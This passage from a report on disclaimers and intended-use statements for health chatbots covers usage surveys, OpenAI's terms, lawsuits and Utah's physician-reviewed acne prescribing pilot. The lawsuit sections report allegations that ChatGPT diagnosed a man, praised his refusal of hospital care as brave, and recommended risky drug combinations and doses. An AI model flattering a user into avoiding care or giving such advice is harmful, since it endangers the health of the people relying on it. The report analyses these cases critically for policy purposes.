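The low-mood chatbot avoids much of this difficulty because it has one purpose and states who should not use it. Its maker could recruit adults with a range of PHQ-9 depression scores, including some just above the upper limit of 9, as well as people who have had a manic episode. Each person would go through the sign-up screens and decide whether the chatbot suited them. The researchers would give the PHQ-9 afterwards so that its questions did not influence the decision.

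The FDA does not expect makers of medicines to test every message on a label, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant could likewise start with a comprehension study of its most dangerous uses. One question might be: "Maria takes a blood thinner and wants a painkiller. According to the statement, can she rely on the assistant's answer?" Researchers could score the replies only if the statement covered medicines. If it read only "AI can make mistakes", they would have no correct answer to compare the replies with.

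## Surveys, lawsuits and supervised deployments

General-purpose assistants are the hardest AI care systems to test in this way and the ones people use most often for health advice. Comparing surveys of what people ask them with the companies' own terms shows how far those uses depart from the role the companies intend.

### How many people ask chatbots about their health

The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in late February and early March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults that June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes.

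A third survey, which Gallup ran with the research group West Health in late 2025, found a share of 25% (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). The three surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 25% and 34% is not good evidence of growth. A later poll by KFF (2026) gives a better comparison, with 29% of adults using AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier.

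### Whether people skip the doctor

In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about their mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional. The mental health figure has a margin of error of about eight points because it is based on only 234 people.

Not following up isn't necessarily misuse, since someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen with food doesn't need an appointment. The figures also don't show that the chatbot kept anyone away from a doctor. About a fifth of users said the cost of care was a major reason they asked AI, and 38% of users under 30 cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about their mental health (30% against 14%). Many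 of these people might not have seen a professional even without chatbots.

The Gallup survey came closer to measuring cause. It asked whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice had led people not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Of those who had recently used AI for health information, 14% answered yes. This is the most direct survey evidence that chatbots sometimes replace care, but it depends on people knowing what they would have done without the advice. It also counts skipping a needless visit for a cold the same as missing a visit for chest pain.

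Raynes and Maese project the result to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 25% of adults have used AI for health and 14% of those skipped a visit, the total is 3.5% of adults, or roughly 9 million. The two totals may be based on different ways of counting users. Either is large enough to matter if even a small share of the skipped visits were urgent.

### Trust and knowledge of the product's role

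Among people in the Gallup survey who had recently used AI for health, about a third trusted the information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly, and 11% believed that AI had given them unsafe advice. Many users are already wary, so a disclaimer that only lowered trust would add little for them. They may lack a way to tell which answers to distrust.

KFF found much higher trust. Among people who had asked AI about physical health, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Gallup gave people a neutral option, which probably explains part of the difference. Trust also rises with use. In an earlier Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, 45% of frequent chatbot users rated the information as highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used chatbots sometimes or rarely. Good experiences may have built that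 trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more.

Regular users are also more confident. In the later KFF poll, 69% of monthly users felt able to tell true from false health information from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who used one occasionally or never. The poll did not test whether they could, and the hearing aid study gives some reason to doubt this kind of confidence.

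The KFF, Pew and Gallup reports give no figures on whether users know what a chatbot's maker intends it for. The closest question was about healthcare providers' use of AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, 46% of respondents were unsure whether AI had played a part in their care, and 32% reported little or no understanding of how providers had used it. Patients may be unable to see what software a clinic runs, whereas people typing into a chatbot at least know they are using one.

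In Pew's June survey, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being part of their own diagnosis or treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). A quarter of adults in the same survey used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms. That quarter could come largely from the 30% who were comfortable, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Some people may also regard a chatbot's answer as background reading and a doctor's use of AI as a decision about them.

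### What OpenAI offers its health feature for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched a health feature in January 2026. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company reported that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It described the feature as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A new version, called Health in ChatGPT, began to reach users in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

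The wording explains the product's role more clearly than "not medical advice", but people use chatbots for more than that role. The table compares the wording with Pew's results, which cover all chatbots, not only ChatGPT.

| Purpose | US adults who use chatbots for it | OpenAI's stated role for its health feature |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what is causing symptoms | 25% | Not intended for diagnosis |
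| Get information about treatments | 22% | Not intended for treatment, which may or may not rule out information about it |
| Learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% | Fits "support, not replace" |
| Understand lab results | 20% | Offered as a use |
| Decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | Addressed only for urgent symptoms and emergencies, when users should seek help |

In Pew's survey, 34% of respondents use chatbots for health, and nearly three-quarters of those users (25% of all respondents) use them to find the cause of symptoms. Most of them probably feel they are getting a diagnosis. Gerke described the same problem with symptom checkers.

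The statement also includes little about who should not rely on the feature. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, has a section on who can use the feature. The section covers the user's country, account and device, including the need for an American account, and explains that parents can turn the feature off for linked teenage accounts. It names no illness or symptom, apart from emergencies, for which the feature is unsuitable, so a man with bipolar disorder could not learn from it whether the feature is suitable for him.

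The statement appears in the launch announcement and near the top of the help page. According to the help page, users set up the feature by choosing their data sources, signing in, giving permission, and updating their conditions, medicines and family history. The listed steps don't include reading or confirming the feature's role, although this would fit naturally after users have told the company which illnesses they have. Once the data has synced, people can ask about it anywhere in ChatGPT. They can also ask health questions without setting up the feature, and may then never have a reason to open the help page.

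### The general terms

Using ChatGPT means agreeing to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The version that took effect on January 1 tells users not to treat output "as a substitute for professional advice" and to check it for accuracy. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need a parent's permission.

Another clause forbids using output about a person for decisions with a "legal or material impact" on that person, including medical ones. The company seems to have had in mind employers, lenders and others who make decisions about other people. Taken literally, the clause could also cover a woman who uses an answer to decide whether her own chest pain needs an ambulance. Few users would guess that from a chat window, so many may break the rule without knowing it, and it does little to guide their behaviour.

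A separate usage policy, which the company revised on October 29, 2025, bars users from obtaining tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. The company told CTV News (*OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*) that the terms had not changed in this respect and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thought the company intended to shift as much responsibility as it could to users. Her reading fits the rule, which limits what users may do without specifying what the software will answer. It also fits the rest of the terms, which cap the company's liability at the greater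 of $100 and the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows.

### The Florida embolism case

On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), describes more than a year of conversations with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. It presents only his side, and no court had tested its claims when he filed it.

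Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. That October he asked why part of his thigh went numb. The answer listed possible causes, explained when to get medical help and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test result. According to the complaint, this answer contained no such advice and ended with an offer to help develop a treatment plan. His lawyers allege that the longer he used the product, the less often it referred him to a professional.

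In June 2025 he had several spells of dizziness, one of them while preaching. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, encouraged him to recover in a recliner, and advised him on when to take prescription drugs. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13 he was taken to intensive care with large blood clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved so little, and one of them rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia.

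OpenAI replied that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* gives the company's position as "ChatGPT is not a doctor". Both statements describe the product's role but don't address the allegation that it took on a different one in these conversations.

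The clearest statements of that role also came too late for Winters, because OpenAI revised its usage policy three months after his embolism and launched the health feature six months after it. In the complaint, the notices that applied at the time are mostly sentences within the answers. The lawyers call them disclaimers, but they were referral advice rather than statements of the system's limits.

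If the account is accurate, it helps fill a gap in the audits, which mostly tested the first answer in a new conversation. Here, referrals allegedly became rarer over months of use. They did not stop entirely, since the complaint mentions an answer in June 2025 that suggested discussing serious conditions with a neurologist, and another that recommended medicines "with a skilled provider". A decline could have occurred because OpenAI updated the model during those months, because the questions became more personal, or because the company expanded the product's memory of earlier chats, and one man's records are not enough to separate these causes.

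It is also uncertain whether a better notice would have changed what he did. By his own account, members of his church and family urged him to get medical care, and he stayed at home. A written notice might not have persuaded him either. But he allegedly trusted the chatbot more than he trusted them, so he might have gone to hospital if it had firmly told him to. That would have been a change to the system's behaviour rather than its labelling.

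Paramedics who examined him after he fell ill in church found his condition stable, which may also have reassured him. His doctors later thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, some of the harm began before the weeks in the recliner, and the advice would mainly have delayed a diagnosis.

### Other lawsuits

The Next Web describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. In a similar, earlier suit in May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleged that ChatGPT had "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The family also alleges that ChatGPT suggested adding Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness.

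Two more suits followed in October. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, he says the chatbot helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was admitted to hospital soon after he began consulting it. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that she died after tapering off her medication, but not what notices she saw or how the company replied.

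Tanatarova also mentions a suit by Iowa's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of hurting children and lying to Iowans. The suit appears to be about child safety and deception in general, not health advice.

All four health cases involve medicines or a decision to stay away from care. To address the medicines, a maker could show the warning "Do not start, stop or change a medicine because of an answer here" whenever someone types the name of a drug. The cases cannot show how often such harm occurs, because people whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital have no reason to sue, and some of those it harmed may never connect the harm with the advice. More than 230 million people ask health questions each week, so a handful of suits could mean either a very low rate of harm or a worrying one.

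### What a court would have to decide

News coverage of these suits reports the plaintiffs' allegations but no ruling on disclaimers, so it doesn't show how far a notice would protect the company. A judge or jury would probably have to consider whether the user saw the notice, whether it was specific enough to warn of the danger, and whether the product's own answers contradicted it. The FDA asks a similar question when a device's design conflicts with its maker's claims. A notice the user never saw would be weak evidence of a warning, even if he had formally agreed to it.

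Some of these disputes may never reach a jury. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most claims, including those that arose before the terms existed, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. Users can still ask a court in San Francisco to decide whether the clause is enforceable. If the company invoked the clause and the court upheld it, an arbitrator could rule on a disclaimer without setting a precedent for courts.

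Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would establish who is legally responsible when medical AI harms a patient, covering developers, doctors and healthcare organisations.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah also has a deployment that depends much less on what users read. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Nolla Health describes the pilot as the first of its kind in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

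Physicians check the system's decisions in three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued | The physician can stop it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| After 500 | Reviews a weekly sample | Nobody may notice it |

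The list of treatments limits the system's role more firmly than a statement to users could. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, can cause severe birth defects. A pregnant woman who ignored every warning still could not get it from this system, because it is a capsule and the list contains only topical products. A state ban on AI therapy limits the role just as firmly, but the pilot keeps the service available.

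The list does not cover every kind of misuse. A patient might mistake another skin disease for acne and describe it in a way that misleads the system, or assume that a prescription means someone has ruled out anything serious. An intended-use statement could still help with both by explaining what acne looks like, which rashes need a doctor and when to stop the treatment.

Physicians who review a long series of correct decisions may stop looking closely. The study of 46 physicians described earlier found that doctors can also give up a correct judgement when a model's answer differs from theirs, and a reviewer in Utah could do the same. Having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice would be a useful safeguard.

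### How much the stages can reveal

Becker's published its report in the month the pilot began, too early to include useful results on patients, but the pilot's thresholds show how much the state could learn. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule. If they find none among 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. Those rates are reasonable for a cream that might irritate the skin but far too high for insulin, where an error could be fatal.

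The weekly sample is a weaker check. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week, makes a serious error with two of them, and a physician reviews 20 cases chosen at random. The sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the errors, so finding the first would take around five weeks on average. By then about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. Reviewing unusual cases first, such as those of patients with other illnesses, could find errors sooner.

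Good results would not prove that the limits caused them. Acne creams carry little risk, so a system with no physician review might have done almost as well. To find out what the review adds, Utah could publish how often physicians changed or rejected a prescription in the first stage, and why. If they changed none of the first 100, the case for loosening the review would be stronger, though a physician who approved everything without looking would produce the same figure. The state could also randomly assign later patients to review before or after treatment, then compare side effects and return visits.

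### Limits a general chatbot could enforce

Much of this would be hard to copy in a product that answers questions on any subject, because nobody can write a short list of everything it may recommend. But general chatbots already enforce some limits. According to its help page, OpenAI's health feature cannot change the records a hospital holds, and it disconnects and deletes a teenager's health data if a parent turns the feature off. The company also checks that sharing matches the user's request before ChatGPT passes health information to another service. These controls work whether or not the user has read about them, whereas the limit on diagnosis and treatment is only stated on the page.

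OpenAI could also enforce parts of that limit. The feature asks users to list their conditions and medicines, so it could use these to decide when a general answer is not enough. If someone who had listed epilepsy asked how to taper off a medicine, the software could decline to give a schedule and show the prescribing clinic's phone number. This rule would sometimes block harmless questions and would miss anyone who had not filled in the list. The company could measure both problems by applying the rule to a random half of users and comparing how many people in each half contacted their clinic.
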